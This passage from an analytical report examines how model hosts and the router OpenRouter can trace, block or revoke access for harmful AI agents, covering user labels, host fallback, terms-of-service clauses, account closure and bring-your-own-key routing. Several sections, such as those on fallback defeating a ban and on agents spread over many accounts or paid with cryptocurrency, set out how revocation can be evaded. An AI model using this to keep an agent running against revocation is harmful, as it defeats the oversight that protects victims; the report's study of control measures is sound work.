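An outage also stops an agent even if nobody knows it exists. To revoke an agent's access, someone must first trace its behaviour to an account, so v is the probability that someone finds the account multiplied by the probability that the router then closes it. A router that found only one in ten abusive accounts, but closed every one it found, would have a v of 0.1.

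The difference is even larger for a group of agents. Suppose 50 agents rely entirely on OpenRouter and are spread evenly over ten accounts. A complete outage stops all 50, probably for less than an hour. Closing one account stops five of them for as long as it stays closed. To stop the rest, someone would have to find the other nine accounts.

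## Whom a single host can identify and ban

A host can't trace abuse to an account as easily as the router can. Under shared capacity, OpenRouter is the host's paying customer, so the host can ban one person or agent only if it can tell that sender's requests from everyone else's.

### What a host learns about the sender

OpenRouter can send the host an upstream identity, which is a label for the user. It makes the label with a hash function, which always turns the same text into the same scrambled string, and the text is hard to recover from the string. A host can therefore recognise a returning user without knowing who they are.

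How finely the labels separate people depends on the host and on OpenRouter's customer. Suppose a company serves 1,000 people through one OpenRouter account:

| Situation | What the host receives | How the 1,000 people look to the host |
|---|---|---|
| The host doesn't require an identity | Apparently no label | Like any other OpenRouter traffic |
| The host requires one, but the company doesn't label its users | One hash for the company's account | Like one user |
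| The host requires one, and the company labels each user | A separate hash for each user | Like 1,000 users |

OpenRouter introduced the labels for end users in May 2025, partly to help prevent abuse (OpenRouter, 2025). A company that uses OpenRouter chooses a label for each of its users, and OpenRouter uses the label to compute the hash without forwarding the original. The company can also register its users with OpenRouter and later mark one as inactive, but this doesn't stop that user's requests. To shut out an abuser everywhere, the company has to block them itself.

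The same arrangement applies to agents. If an operator runs 50 agents through one account without labels, a host that requires an identity sees a single user, and blocking that user stops all 50 at that host. If the operator labels each agent, the host can block one and leave the other 49 running. Labels therefore suit a business that wants to isolate one bad user, but they help much less when the operator is the abuser, because the host then relies on labels the abuser chose. OpenRouter's page on user tracking doesn't specify whether a host can tell that two labels come from the same account. If the host can't, only OpenRouter could block them together.

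### Which hosts receive an identity

OpenRouter sends a host an identity "when a provider requires" one, but its page on user tracking doesn't list the hosts that do. OpenRouter's catalogue records this requirement for each host, according to pkg.go.dev's *openingrouter* (2026), the documentation for an independent program that reads the catalogue. The catalogue also records whether OpenRouter sends each host the client's IP address, the network address from which a request came. The documentation lists these entries without their values, so it doesn't show which hosts require an identity or receive IP addresses.

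The cloud company Vercel, which runs a rival router, is more specific about which requests carry a customer's label. According to its *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* (2026), Vercel forwards the label with requests for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, even when another company's cloud serves them, and with requests for models that Meta serves. All three companies develop their own models, and none mainly runs other developers' open-weight models. If OpenRouter does the same, many hosts of open-weight models receive no label, but Vercel's practice is only indirect evidence of OpenRouter's.

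Without a label, a host can still look for clues in the text. An agent resends its instructions and history at every step, so a host could link the steps of one task by the opening text they share. Linking tasks over several days is harder, especially for a host that doesn't keep prompts. OpenRouter distinguishes zero-retention hosts, which don't routinely store text after processing it, from "safety retention" hosts, which may keep any prompt or response, but only to prevent abuse.

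According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, but OpenAI's existing safety systems for zero-retention customers check each interaction separately. OpenAI is testing a system that would look for patterns across related interactions and send the company a narrow warning without the underlying text. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic instead keeps data from business customers of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for 30 days. Both companies can set such conditions because they control their models. A customer of open-weight models can choose to use only zero-retention hosts, which are the least able to spot a pattern of abuse.

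### Four kinds of refusal

A host that objects to a sender can act at four levels, with very different effects on other people.

| What the host does | Who loses service at that host | Who else may suffer | Do other hosts still serve the sender? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses one request | The sender, for that request | Usually nobody | Yes, though a content refusal doesn't trigger host fallback |
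| Blocks one upstream identity | One end user, or a customer's whole account | Other unlabelled users of that account | Yes |
| Closes OpenRouter's account | Every customer who comes through OpenRouter | Customers who broke no rule | Yes |
| Asks OpenRouter to suspend a customer | That customer | The customer's own users | It depends on how much OpenRouter suspends |

A refused request is the mildest case, because the host may accept the sender's next one. When a request fails a moderation check, OpenRouter returns an error with the reasons, up to 100 characters of the flagged text, and the name of the host that required the check. A refusal can affect an agent for longer, because the flagged text may become part of the history the agent resends, and the same filter could then stop later steps too.

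OpenAI's rules allow it to move from refusing requests to blocking users. Its *Safety checks*, which covers GPT-5 and later models, describes a "safety identifier", a label like the one OpenRouter sends. If OpenAI suspects a violation, it may hold back an answer while it runs more checks, and it stops the request if a check fails. If it is highly confident that a user has broken its rules, it blocks the user's identifier from its models, and it currently cannot unblock one. It applies these restrictions to risky or suspicious activity in biology and chemistry.

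The paying organisation can lose access as well. When an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to GPT-5. For shared capacity, that organisation would presumably be OpenRouter, so the router has a strong reason to pass on user identifiers. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* doesn't require identifiers but recommends them, partly because they make it less likely that one user's misuse disrupts everyone else.

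Hosts sometimes block a paying customer as a whole. Vidibor (2025), in *AzureOpenAI Error*, asked for emergency help after Microsoft's Azure cloud temporarily blocked a "resource", the unit of service through which a customer uses OpenAI's models there. The error message referred to behaviour that might violate Azure's content policy, and the block was stopping Vidibor's production traffic. A host that blocked OpenRouter in this way to stop one agent would lose the income from all the customers who came through the router, and the agent could continue at another host.

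A host can target an account more precisely by asking OpenRouter to act. The host may not know who sent a request, but it can report when the request arrived and which model it used. OpenRouter could probably match those details to an account in its request logs, even if it hadn't kept the text. Without the host's report, a router that stores no prompts couldn't connect the text to an account.

### Whom OpenRouter's terms mean by "Model Provider"

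It is unclear how much access the customer would then lose, because OpenRouter's contracts don't clearly define "Model Provider". The *Terms of Service* (2026) allow OpenRouter to suspend a customer's access to any model at the request of "the applicable Model Provider". The customer must then settle the matter with that company, which "retains sole control over access to its Model". The terms never define the phrase, and OpenRouter's contract for large customers, the *Enterprise Access Agreement* (2026), defines an "AI Model Provider" only as the provider of the model.

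The clause on uploaded files gives the best clue to what "Model Provider" means. Under it, OpenRouter sends a file to the Model Provider that the customer selects, or that OpenRouter selects for the customer, to process the request. The company that processes the request is a host. But the phrase "sole control" fits the developer of a closed model much better than it fits one host among many.

The July version of DeepSeek V4 Flash had 32 hosts in September, and no company had sole control over access to it. DeepSeek can't stop other companies from running weights they have already downloaded, and no host can shut down the other 31. A host can control access to an open-weight model only in the sense that it controls access to its own copy.

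OpenRouter's power to suspend is broader than a single host's, because its terms let it suspend access to a whole model. If one of the 32 hosts of V4 Flash complained about a customer, OpenRouter could block the customer at that host only, or at all 32 by suspending the customer's access to V4 Flash through the router. The terms allow the wider suspension but do not require it. OpenRouter can also end a customer's access to the whole service after a complaint about their content.

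OpenRouter expects hosts to act against individuals. It warns in its terms that unauthorised red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model break its rules) is likely to lead Model Providers to terminate a customer's account and access. The warning doesn't specify whether a host would block the customer's label itself or ask OpenRouter to do it. If a host receives no labels, asking OpenRouter is the only practical option.

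### Why closed models are easier to withhold

The developer of a closed model can impose its rules on customers of every company that sells the model. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers many developers' models through a service called Bedrock. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic itself sells its models there under its own contract. Customers must follow Anthropic's usage policy and its list of supported countries, may not resell access without its approval, and must help it verify their identity if it reasonably asks. Anthropic can suspend a business if one of that business's users breaks the rules.

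AWS is the seller of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models on Bedrock. The additional terms for these models are mostly links to their licences, which set the conditions for using the weights. Customers contract with AWS for the service, so Alibaba has no customer accounts there that it could close.

An open-weight developer can still ban people from its own service. According to Kimi's *Account suspension & appeals*, the Chinese company Moonshot's platform for its Kimi models can refuse service to users who break its rules, or freeze or close their accounts. Such a ban doesn't apply on other companies' services that host Kimi models, because those companies run the models on their own machines and decide whom to serve.

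Control over a closed model doesn't make every ban universal either. Vidibor wrote that they might have to switch from Azure to Google's Gemini or to OpenAI, so they evidently hoped OpenAI would accept a customer Azure had blocked. A year earlier, Xu (2024), in *azure openai Your resource has been temporarily blocked*, posted the same Azure error, and another user replied that they had temporarily moved to OpenRouter, at a slightly higher price. These are only two forum threads, and the reply doesn't name the model, but they suggest that sellers of the same closed model don't automatically enforce each other's bans. The model's developer could require them to by contract, whereas no one has that power over sellers of an open-weight model.

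### What could make hosts refuse together

Having several hosts protects an agent only if they decide separately. In the earlier calculation, c was the chance that a common decision leads all of them to refuse. This could result from a legal order, shared abuse reports, a licence condition or dependence on the same cloud, but the evidence for each is limited.

A court or government could order every host in its jurisdiction to refuse someone. But a host that sees only a hash, or no label, would find it hard to follow an order that names a person. OpenRouter has the customer's account details, so an order to OpenRouter would be more useful. Hosts could more easily apply an order against a whole country, because OpenRouter tries to tell them which country each request comes from. OpenRouter's terms also bar customers from using models whose providers exclude their region. Anthropic's contract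 on Bedrock lets Anthropic end service immediately if it reasonably believes that the law forbids providing that service. These clauses show that companies have prepared for legal restrictions, but they don't show that several hosts have refused the same user under one order.

OpenRouter screens requests for child sexual abuse material, even when the customer has chosen zero retention, and may keep flagged content for human review and reporting. US law requires it to report apparent abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, but a report doesn't legally require every host to ban the sender. OpenRouter's suspension rules don't mention a list of banned users shared among hosts.

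Such a list would also need labels that hosts could compare. Vercel sends the same identifier to whichever listed company serves the request, so two of these companies could in principle discover that they had blocked the same user. OpenRouter's page on user tracking doesn't specify whether a user has the same hash at every host. Hosts that receive no label couldn't use the list at all, but each could complain to OpenRouter, which would then hold all their reports without the hosts exchanging any.

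A licence can bind every company that downloads the weights, so it gives the developer of an open-weight model some influence over hosts. Databricks' *Applicable model terms* lists models whose terms apply to customers on top of their contract with Databricks, a data company that also serves models. The list includes Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it doesn't show that the model's terms require any host to ban anyone. A licence condition could lead all hosts to exclude the same kind of use. It would be less effective against a particular person, since each host would still have to discover who had broken the condition.

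Hosts that rent machines from the same cloud company can lose service together, as several AI services did in the Amazon outage of October 2025. This dependence also appears in contracts. Anthropic's Bedrock terms let it suspend customers if a supplier cuts off a service that it needs to serve them. But a cloud company is badly placed to remove one agent, because its customer is the host, and closing the host's account would stop everyone who used it. Two listings are more likely to refuse the same request because one host forwards requests to the other, as Novita did to MiniMax, than because both use the same cloud.

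For a single person or agent, the most plausible common decision is one that OpenRouter makes after a complaint or an order. The other causes apply better to categories of users than to individuals, or depend on labels that many hosts may not have. This suggests that hosts acting without OpenRouter would seldom all refuse the same customer, though it doesn't give a number for c.

### When fallback defeats a ban

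Fallback makes a ban by one host largely ineffective when an open-weight model has many hosts and the customer accepts all of them. Suppose 20 hosts charge the same price, so each gets 5 percent of first tries, and one of them blocks an agent. If the refusal triggers fallback, the agent loses only a little time. If it doesn't, the agent's program has to repeat the refused requests. A task of 300 steps would then take about 316 tries, assuming OpenRouter picked a host independently for each try.

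A ban by a cheap host on a short list has more effect. In the earlier three-host example, the $1 host gets 73 percent of first tries. If it refused the agent without triggering fallback, the same 300 steps would take about 1,130 tries. Failed attempts are normally free, so the agent would mainly lose time. A program that gave up after one or two refusals would stop, even though the other two hosts would still serve it.

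In other cases, fallback wouldn't help even a persistent program. About 23 percent of requests on OpenRouter go to models with only one host, and a ban by that host ends access to the model through the router. A ban has much the same effect on customers who use OpenRouter's settings to turn fallback off or allow only one host. Host fallback doesn't help after a content refusal either. The developer of a closed model can refuse a customer and require its authorised sellers to do the same.

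The remaining exception applies even to a model with 32 hosts. If one host persuades OpenRouter to suspend the customer's access to the model, OpenRouter won't pass the customer's requests to the other 31. A host that can recognise an agent's requests can block them from its own machines without help, but it needs OpenRouter's agreement to stop the agent from reaching the same model on other hosts through OpenRouter.

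## What the router operator can revoke, and from whom

OpenRouter can cut off a customer without any host's agreement, because it checks every request before a host receives it. It can block anything from one API key's spending to all its customers' access to a model. Its contract with customers puts few limits on these powers. Finding the right account is harder than cutting it off.

### From one key to every customer

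OpenRouter's terms of service of 31 August 2026 allow it to act at several levels:

| Measure | What stops | What still works at OpenRouter |
|---|---|---|
| Limit a key's spending | Requests with that key, once it reaches the limit | The customer's other keys |
| Revoke a key | Every program that uses the key | The account and its other keys |
| Suspend a customer's access to a model | That customer's requests for the model | The customer's access to other models |
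| Close an account | All the customer's requests | Nothing for that customer |
| Remove a model | Everyone's requests for the model | All other models |

Customers usually set spending limits themselves. A step in the earlier V4 Flash example cost about 1.46 cents, so the $100 limit on the keys that OpenRouter creates at sign-up would cover just over 6,800 steps. One agent could finish 22 tasks of 300 steps, but a thousand copies sharing the key would get about seven steps each. The limit takes effect even if nobody has noticed the agent. But the agent's operator can raise it, so it protects against accidents and thieves more than against an operator who means harm.

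Clause 3.2 lets OpenRouter suspend, revoke or limit a key or an account if it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, the customer, itself or any third party. A stranger whose website an agent is attacking would count as a third party, so OpenRouter could act without showing that the customer broke a rule. It can also revoke a stolen key to protect the owner, who normally has to pay for whatever the thief uses. The owner can then create a new key. A hostile customer could also create a new key, so OpenRouter would have to restrict that customer's account as well.

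Under clause 5.5, OpenRouter can suspend a customer's access to a model if it reasonably believes that the customer has broken or may break the model's terms, or if a Model Provider requests it. OpenRouter promises to make commercially reasonable efforts to give written notice first. An agent that loses V4 Flash this way can switch to any of several hundred other models that can do its job.

Clause 5.9 requires customers to promptly supply information that OpenRouter reasonably requests to check their compliance with a model's terms. If they don't, OpenRouter may suspend their access to the model or to the whole service.

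Some companies bar certain organisations or countries from using their models. Clause 5.7 forbids customers from using OpenRouter to get around these exclusions, including by disguising their location. If a customer breaches the clause, OpenRouter can immediately end their access to the whole service, including models they were allowed to use. The clause predates the August terms. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' contracts, recorded a correction to it in May, before which customers had been promising that they "will now allow" the forbidden use.

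Under OpenRouter's termination clause, a customer who breaks any of the terms automatically loses permission to use the service and forfeits any unused credits. OpenRouter may also close any account "at any time for any reason or no reason", with or without notice, in which case it refunds the remaining credits within 30 days.

OpenRouter may add or remove models at any time, and removing a model is its broadest way to revoke access. Removing V4 Flash would cut off every agent that reaches the model through OpenRouter, along with every harmless use of it there. An agent that could switch to a different model would lose little, so removal is a poor way to stop one customer.

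### What changed in August 2026

OpenRouter revised its terms twice in August. The first revision added the clause on revoking keys, made customers responsible for nearly all activity under their keys, and required them to report suspected theft. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) dates that revision to 5 August, when the site detected it.

The second revision took effect on 31 August. According to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) for that version, it raised the minimum age from 13 to 18 and removed an exception for younger users with a parent's permission. It also added rules for uploaded files. OpenRouter may scan files for malware and child sexual abuse material, suspend the uploader, and report them to the authorities. OpenRouter may also close the accounts of people who repeatedly infringe copyright.

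ConductAtlas uses a model to write its summaries, but the current terms contain all these provisions. ConductAtlas (2026) recorded that in May the terms already allowed OpenRouter to close accounts at its own discretion, so neither revision let it cut off anyone it couldn't have cut off before. The revisions gave it more specific grounds for acting, and the first explicitly added a measure milder than closing the account.

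### What OpenRouter has to know before it can act

To use any of these powers on one agent, OpenRouter needs to know which account the agent uses. OpenRouter's default activity records can show a sudden jump in volume, but not whether an agent is writing software or stealing passwords.

OpenRouter stores the text for its own use only if the customer has turned on prompt logging, and someone planning harm has little reason to do that. It also uses a model to sort requests into categories for its public statistics, but without prompt logging, it doesn't keep the text after sorting it or link the category to an account.

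OpenRouter can still inspect text as it passes through. Its automated screening for abuse material also covers malware. It also warns that its monitoring systems will flag unauthorised attempts to make models break their rules. But a filter that looks for known files would miss fraud conducted in ordinary language.

A precise report from outside can fill part of the gap. OpenRouter handles more than 500 trillion tokens a month. If every request contained 100,000 tokens, that would be about 1,900 requests a second, and more if requests were shorter. If a victim knows only the minute of an attack, more than 100,000 requests therefore match the report. A more detailed report from a host may match only one.

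OpenRouter also sees where requests come from. OpenRouter's *Questions* includes a help topic on the error customers get when their IP address isn't on their account's list of permitted addresses, and another on giving each of a customer's users a separate key with its own spending limit. These features limit what a thief can do with a key and make problems easier to trace.

### Whether the owner of a closed account can return

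Registering with OpenRouter requires little information. The terms mention a password and an email address or other contact details. The smallest credit purchase is $5, payable by card through Stripe or with cryptocurrency through Coinbase. No clause requires every new customer to prove their identity, although OpenRouter could ask for evidence under clause 5.9.

New customers must confirm that OpenRouter has never suspended or removed them, and they may not use a false identity or open multiple accounts. Anyone who opens a new account after OpenRouter has removed them has therefore already broken the terms, and OpenRouter can close that account without waiting for further harm.

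To revoke someone's access, a router operator first has to recognise them. A card payment links an account to a bank, which has usually checked its customer's identity, while a cryptocurrency payment links it to a wallet, which may have no name attached. Closing an account therefore works better against companies and people who use their real details than against people willing to lie about who they are.

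Sometimes the account holder isn't the person sending the requests. Willison (2026) summarises an investigation by Matt Lenhard into resellers, mostly in China, who pool API keys from many sources and sell discounted access to models. Some abuse free trials or use stolen credit cards. If a router closes one account in such a pool, the reseller can send its buyers' requests through the other accounts. The investigation covers AI services in general. OpenRouter's terms forbid this kind of resale.

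### A thousand agents on one key or on a thousand accounts

If a thousand copies of an agent share one OpenRouter key and OpenRouter revokes it, every copy's next request fails, wherever the copies are running and whichever hosts they were using. OpenRouter doesn't need to know how many copies exist. If it also suspends the account, the agent's operator can't issue a replacement key. An operator who has lost control of the copies can also stop them by deleting the key.

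If a thousand people each run one copy on their own account, OpenRouter has to identify each account separately, and stopping the whole group requires near-perfect detection. The table assumes OpenRouter finds each account independently with the same probability.

| Chance of finding each account | Agents still running, on average | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | practically zero |
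| 99% | 10 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 37% |

New accounts make the task harder. Let p be the share of the remaining accounts that OpenRouter finds and closes each day, and a the number of new accounts that join the group each day. The group stops shrinking when closures equal arrivals, which happens at a/p accounts. If OpenRouter closes 10 percent a day and no new accounts join, about 42 of the original thousand are left after 30 days. If five new accounts join each day, the group levels off at 50.

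Most real groups would fall between these two cases. If one operator had opened all thousand accounts and paid for them with 20 cards, OpenRouter could use each card to find about 50 accounts. It could close them without showing what each agent had done, because the terms forbid one person from holding several accounts.

The account holders might also be victims, for example if an agent were using a thousand stolen keys. They would want to help stop it, since they have to pay for the usage. Their spending limits would stop some copies of the agent before OpenRouter had identified anything.

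### Innocent users behind the same key

Many keys belong to apps that serve other people. If an app uses one key to send requests for 10,000 people, and one of them runs a harmful agent, revoking the key stops the agent but also cuts off the other 9,999. Those users may never have heard of OpenRouter and will see only that the app has stopped working.

The terms make the app's owner responsible for what its customers do. Clause 5.5 does allow OpenRouter to suspend an app's customers from a model without suspending the app, but OpenRouter can tell customers apart only if the app labels them or gives each one a separate key. Otherwise OpenRouter has to ask the app's owner to find the abuser, which takes time and depends on the owner's cooperation.

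In *Account Deactivated in Error*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer in Britain appealed against OpenAI's closure of an account that served several consumer apps. The developer suspected that some users had been in restricted countries, and wrote that they couldn't control where all their users were. This is one person's account of a dispute with OpenAI, but OpenRouter's rules on restricted countries could put its customers in the same position.

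Someone who runs an agent through a popular app is partly protected by the app's other users. The more users there are, the more harm revoking the app's access would do, and the more reason OpenRouter has to warn the app first. The agent can keep working in the meantime.

### What OpenRouter has done in practice

The best-documented cases affected whole groups of customers or hosts. In May 2026, OpenRouter stopped accepting card and cryptocurrency payments from accounts registered in Russia, according to Rambler's *Популярный агрегатор нейросетей OpenRouter отказался от денег россиян*. The accounts stayed open, and customers could spend their remaining credits or ask for a refund, except on cryptocurrency payments. Free models would also keep working, but eventually with a limit of 20 requests a day, so a task needing 300 requests would take 15 days.

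Refusing payment is a slow way to stop an agent, because the agent can keep running on credits its operator has already bought. OpenRouter sells up to $25,000 of credits in one transaction, enough for about 1.7 million steps at the earlier price, though it reserves the right to cancel credits after a year.

OpenRouter's removal of three hosts in November affected all its customers. IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商* gives three reasons: Novita had forwarded requests to MiniMax, someone had downloaded stored prompts from Together AI without permission, and an intruder had broken into a Phala server that handled requests for DeepSeek models. OpenRouter acted to protect its customers' data. The case shows that it is willing to drop a supplier, but it doesn't show how OpenRouter treats a customer who causes harm.

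There is much less evidence about individual accounts, and all of it comes from forum posts. In spring 2026, a poster on a programmers' forum claimed that OpenRouter had closed accounts in waves and without warning, and that many online services had shut down as a result. The poster believed that OpenRouter didn't allow apps to give their own users access. OpenRouter's chief operating officer replied that apps can do this if they follow the terms, and that hundreds or even thousands already do. The officer didn't confirm the closures or give a reason for them.

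Another poster guessed that the closed accounts had bought credits with cryptocurrency obtained through crime and resold the access for clean money. OpenRouter's terms forbid both, but the poster offered no proof. Nobody in these discussions said how many accounts were closed, so we can't tell from them how often OpenRouter closes accounts or how often it is wrong to.

### What Stripe's purchase changes

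Stripe announced on 19 August 2026 that it had agreed to buy OpenRouter. It announced on 10 November that the purchase was complete, according to Stripe Japan's *Stripe、OpenRouter の買収を完了* (2026). Neither company disclosed the price. SiliconANGLE's *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter in reported $7.5B deal* (2026) collects press estimates ranging from just over $7 billion to more than $8 billion. IT之家 reports that investors had valued OpenRouter at about $1.3 billion in May.

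Stripe already processed OpenRouter's card payments before the sale. OpenRouter had records of what each account used, Stripe had records of who paid for it, and one company now owns both. Stripe also handles payments for millions of other businesses, so it may recognise a card that somebody has used for fraud elsewhere. In announcing the sale, OpenRouter praised Stripe as the best company at managing fraud and abuse, which OpenRouter expects to become harder for AI companies to manage.

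Combined records could make it much easier to recognise a returning owner or connect accounts that share a card. None of the companies' announcements mentions using payment records this way. The method would also miss customers who pay through Coinbase, an option the August terms still offered.

Stripe's purchase of OpenRouter could also make a mistaken ban more harmful. If Stripe treated a ban on one service as a reason for a ban on the other, a software company that collects payments through Stripe and buys its AI models through OpenRouter would lose its income and its models together. Stripe hasn't announced such a policy, but it would be easier to run under one owner than across two separate companies. Forrester's *Stripe Is Acquiring OpenRouter To Control The AI Consumption Layer*, an analyst's commentary, calls OpenRouter a "strategic control point".

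Stripe Japan wants businesses to track their AI use and spending by department, product and customer. This might reduce the harm to innocent users, because an app with such records could find an abusive customer more quickly, and OpenRouter would have less reason to cut off the whole app.

OpenRouter has promised to remain neutral under its new owner, treating models and hosts equally and routing in the user's interest. The promise doesn't limit the company's right to choose its customers, and the termination clause is as broad as before.

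### Whether to rely on this power

The main argument for relying on a router is that one decision can stop an agent at dozens of hosts, including those that receive no label for the sender. The router operator needs no court order and no help from the agent's operator. The router operator can also withdraw one customer's access to an open-weight model within moments and restore it just as quickly, even though nobody can recall the model once people have downloaded it.

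OpenRouter can also respond cautiously. If a host reported a suspicious agent, OpenRouter's existing terms would let it lower the key's spending limit, ask the customer for an explanation, and then either restore the key or close the account.

Wrongly closing accounts is a serious problem at OpenRouter's size, because abusers are probably a tiny minority of its customers. Suppose 1,000 of its 10 million customers are running harmful agents, and a detector catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 900 harmful customers and about 10,000 innocent ones. If OpenRouter closed every flagged account, about 92 percent of the closures would be wrong.

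A second check by human reviewers would greatly reduce wrongful closures. If reviewers cleared 99 percent of the innocent customers who were flagged and confirmed 90 percent of the harmful ones, OpenRouter would close 810 harmful accounts and about 100 innocent ones. The reviewers would have to examine nearly 11,000 cases, often without the text of the requests. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an automatic flag is a better reason to investigate a customer than to close an account.

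Linking accounts can also cause mistakes. IT之家's *曝 ChatGPT 突现封号风波，200 美元 Pro 用户也遭殃* describes complaints from ChatGPT users in November 2026. One paying user reported losing an account because OpenAI had linked it to another account that the company had already closed. The user denied having any other account, appealed, and was rejected about an hour later. OpenAI hadn't explained the case publicly, so the user may have been wrong or untruthful. But if Stripe's data led OpenRouter to close more accounts over such links, OpenRouter would need a reliable way to correct false matches.

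OpenRouter's terms describe no internal appeal against closing an account, and they refer a customer suspended from one model to the Model Provider. Most other disputes go to arbitration, which a customer can begin only 30 days after OpenRouter receives a formal notice. OpenRouter refunds the filing fee for claims of up to $10,000. Because OpenRouter may close an account for no reason, a customer would struggle to argue that the closure broke the contract, but could more easily argue a claim over unused credits.

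Companies can correct mistaken suspensions when they choose to. A reply in *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, mentions a mass suspension on 5 July 2026 that OpenAI later reported as resolved. The reply suggests that one user's account may have stayed closed because their appeal was processed before the general fix. OpenRouter could reduce the harm from mistaken suspensions by promising a prompt human review, and by lowering limits instead of closing accounts while it investigates. Its terms permit this but don't require it.

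The remaining objection is about who should hold this power. OpenRouter can refuse anyone without giving a reason, and its payment decisions have already affected an entire country's customers. It isn't a court or a regulator, and the people it refuses have no say in its rules. They can go elsewhere, since many hosts sell access to open-weight models directly, but this makes justified closures less effective as well as making wrongful ones less serious. If hosts and other routers began to copy OpenRouter's closures, both harmful agents and customers cut off by mistake would have fewer places to go.

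## What changes when users bring their own host keys

With bring your own key (BYOK), OpenRouter sends a customer's requests through the customer's own account with a host. The host can then see whose requests it is serving and can close that customer's account. OpenRouter can still refuse to forward the requests, but it can't cancel the host key, because the host issued it.

### How a request travels under the customer's own key

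Suppose the operator of an agent that runs on V4 Flash opens an account with one of the model's hosts. The operator accepts the host's terms, arranges to pay it, creates an API key there and saves it in OpenRouter's settings. According to OpenRouter's *Bring your own API Keys*, the company encrypts the keys it stores.

The agent's program doesn't change. It still sends every request to OpenRouter with an OpenRouter key, and it never handles the host key. OpenRouter attaches the host key before forwarding the request, and the host bills the operator directly.

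Companies have commercial reasons to bring their own host keys (BYOK). They may have credits from a host, a negotiated price or reserved capacity, according to OpenRouter's *October 2025 BYOK platform fee update* (2025). OpenRouter supported BYOK for more than 60 hosts at that time.

OpenRouter doesn't offer BYOK on its free plan. On the two standard paid plans, according to OpenRouter's *Pricing*, the first $25,000 of usage a month, valued at OpenRouter's list prices, is free of OpenRouter fees. Above that, OpenRouter deducts 5 percent of the list price from the customer's credits. At the earlier price of about 1.46 cents a step, the allowance covers about 1.7 million steps a month, and the fee on each further step is about 0.07 cents. The previous allowance was a million requests a month, so the new one covers more steps for agents whose steps cost less than 2.5 cents.

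A customer's own key doesn't override the router's other rules. If a customer accepts only hosts that keep no prompts, OpenRouter won't send requests to a host that keeps them, even if the customer has a valid key for it. The customer can declare that their contract with the host rules out retention, and OpenRouter accepts this without checking.

By default, OpenRouter does not count spending through users' own host keys towards the budgets that an organisation sets for its workspaces and members. A runaway agent could therefore run up a large bill at the host while using little of the OpenRouter budget. Unless the organisation chooses to include this spending, it has to rely on whatever limits the host offers.

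### The order in which OpenRouter tries the keys

Customers mark each host key as either "prioritized" or "fallback". If a request doesn't list hosts in order, OpenRouter makes its attempts in this sequence:

1. It tries the customer's prioritised keys, at every host where the customer has one.
2. It tries shared capacity, in the router's normal order.
3. It tries the customer's fallback keys.

Customers can also list hosts in order of preference, and OpenRouter has changed how it treats these lists. An earlier guide, OpenRouter's *BYOK*, describes a rule under which OpenRouter always tried the customer's own keys first, regardless of the list's order. In its example, a customer lists Amazon Bedrock first and Google Vertex AI, Google's equivalent service, second, but has a key only for Vertex, so Vertex goes first. OpenRouter now follows the customer's order and gives the customer's own key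 priority only within each host.

| Attempt | Earlier rule | Current rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vertex, customer's key | Bedrock, shared capacity |
| 2 | Bedrock, shared capacity | Vertex, customer's key |
| 3 | Vertex, shared capacity | Vertex, shared capacity |

The change matters when a host has revoked a customer's key. In OpenRouter's current example, a customer has keys for Bedrock and Vertex and lists Bedrock, Vertex and Anthropic, in that order. OpenRouter tries the customer's key at Bedrock, then shared capacity at Bedrock, then Vertex. If Amazon had revoked the customer's key, OpenRouter's second attempt would send the same request to Amazon again under OpenRouter's own account.

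### Settings that rule out shared capacity

Each prioritised key has a setting called "Shared capacity fallback", which replaced a simpler switch named "Always use for this provider". Its four levels determine how much access a host can cut off by revoking the key.

| Level | Shared capacity at the same host | Other hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Use shared capacity (default) | Yes | Yes |
| Never use shared capacity for models this key applies to | Not for those models | Yes |
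| Never use shared capacity for any model on this provider | No | Yes |
| Never use any other provider or key for this key's models | Not for those models | Not for those models |

At the second and third levels, the customer loses one host after a revocation, but the others can still handle the request. One host can end the customer's access to a model through the router only at the fourth level. OpenRouter then returns a 404 error, unless the customer has another working key set to the same level.

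Few operators of open-weight agents are likely to end up at the fourth level by accident. A key from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google set to that level covers all of that company's closed models, but open-weight models such as gpt-oss-120b keep their normal routing unless the customer selects them. With a key from any other host, the customer has to select the models one by one.

### When the host revokes the key

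OpenRouter doesn't list the status codes that make it switch from a customer's own key to shared capacity, but a revoked key very probably counts as a failure. In its debugging advice, OpenRouter explains that a 401 from a host is a sign of an invalid or revoked key, and it includes 401 among the codes customers may find in the record of attempts. It also says that, in a related case, it moves on to the next option if Amazon rejects a request because the customer's key specifies a nonexistent regional version of a model.

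The agent would then continue on shared capacity, possibly at the host that had just revoked the key. Suppose the customer in the earlier three-host example has a key only at the $1 host and hasn't specified a host order. If the refusal doesn't change that host's routing priority, OpenRouter's next attempt will go back to it about 73 percent of the time.

Shared capacity costs credits, so the agent can continue only while its operator has credits left. An operator who pays the host directly may keep a small balance at OpenRouter. The minimum purchase of $5 would cover about 340 steps on V4 Flash, enough for one 300-step task but not two.

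Customers may not notice when a router switches from their key to its own. *AI Gateway* (2026), a post on Vercel's forum, documents a case involving Vercel's router. OpenAI rejects any request whose user label is longer than 64 characters. The poster sent requests through Vercel with an OpenAI key and labels of different lengths. The poster's key worked for labels of up to 64 characters. For longer labels, OpenAI refused the request, then Vercel sent it to OpenAI again under its own key, and it succeeded. The status code, headers and response time all looked normal, and only Vercel's records showed which key had been used.

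The post shows a host, OpenAI, refusing a request under the customer's key and accepting it moments later under the router's. The refused request was badly formed, so the post doesn't show how OpenAI treats a banned customer.

### Whether the host would recognise the customer

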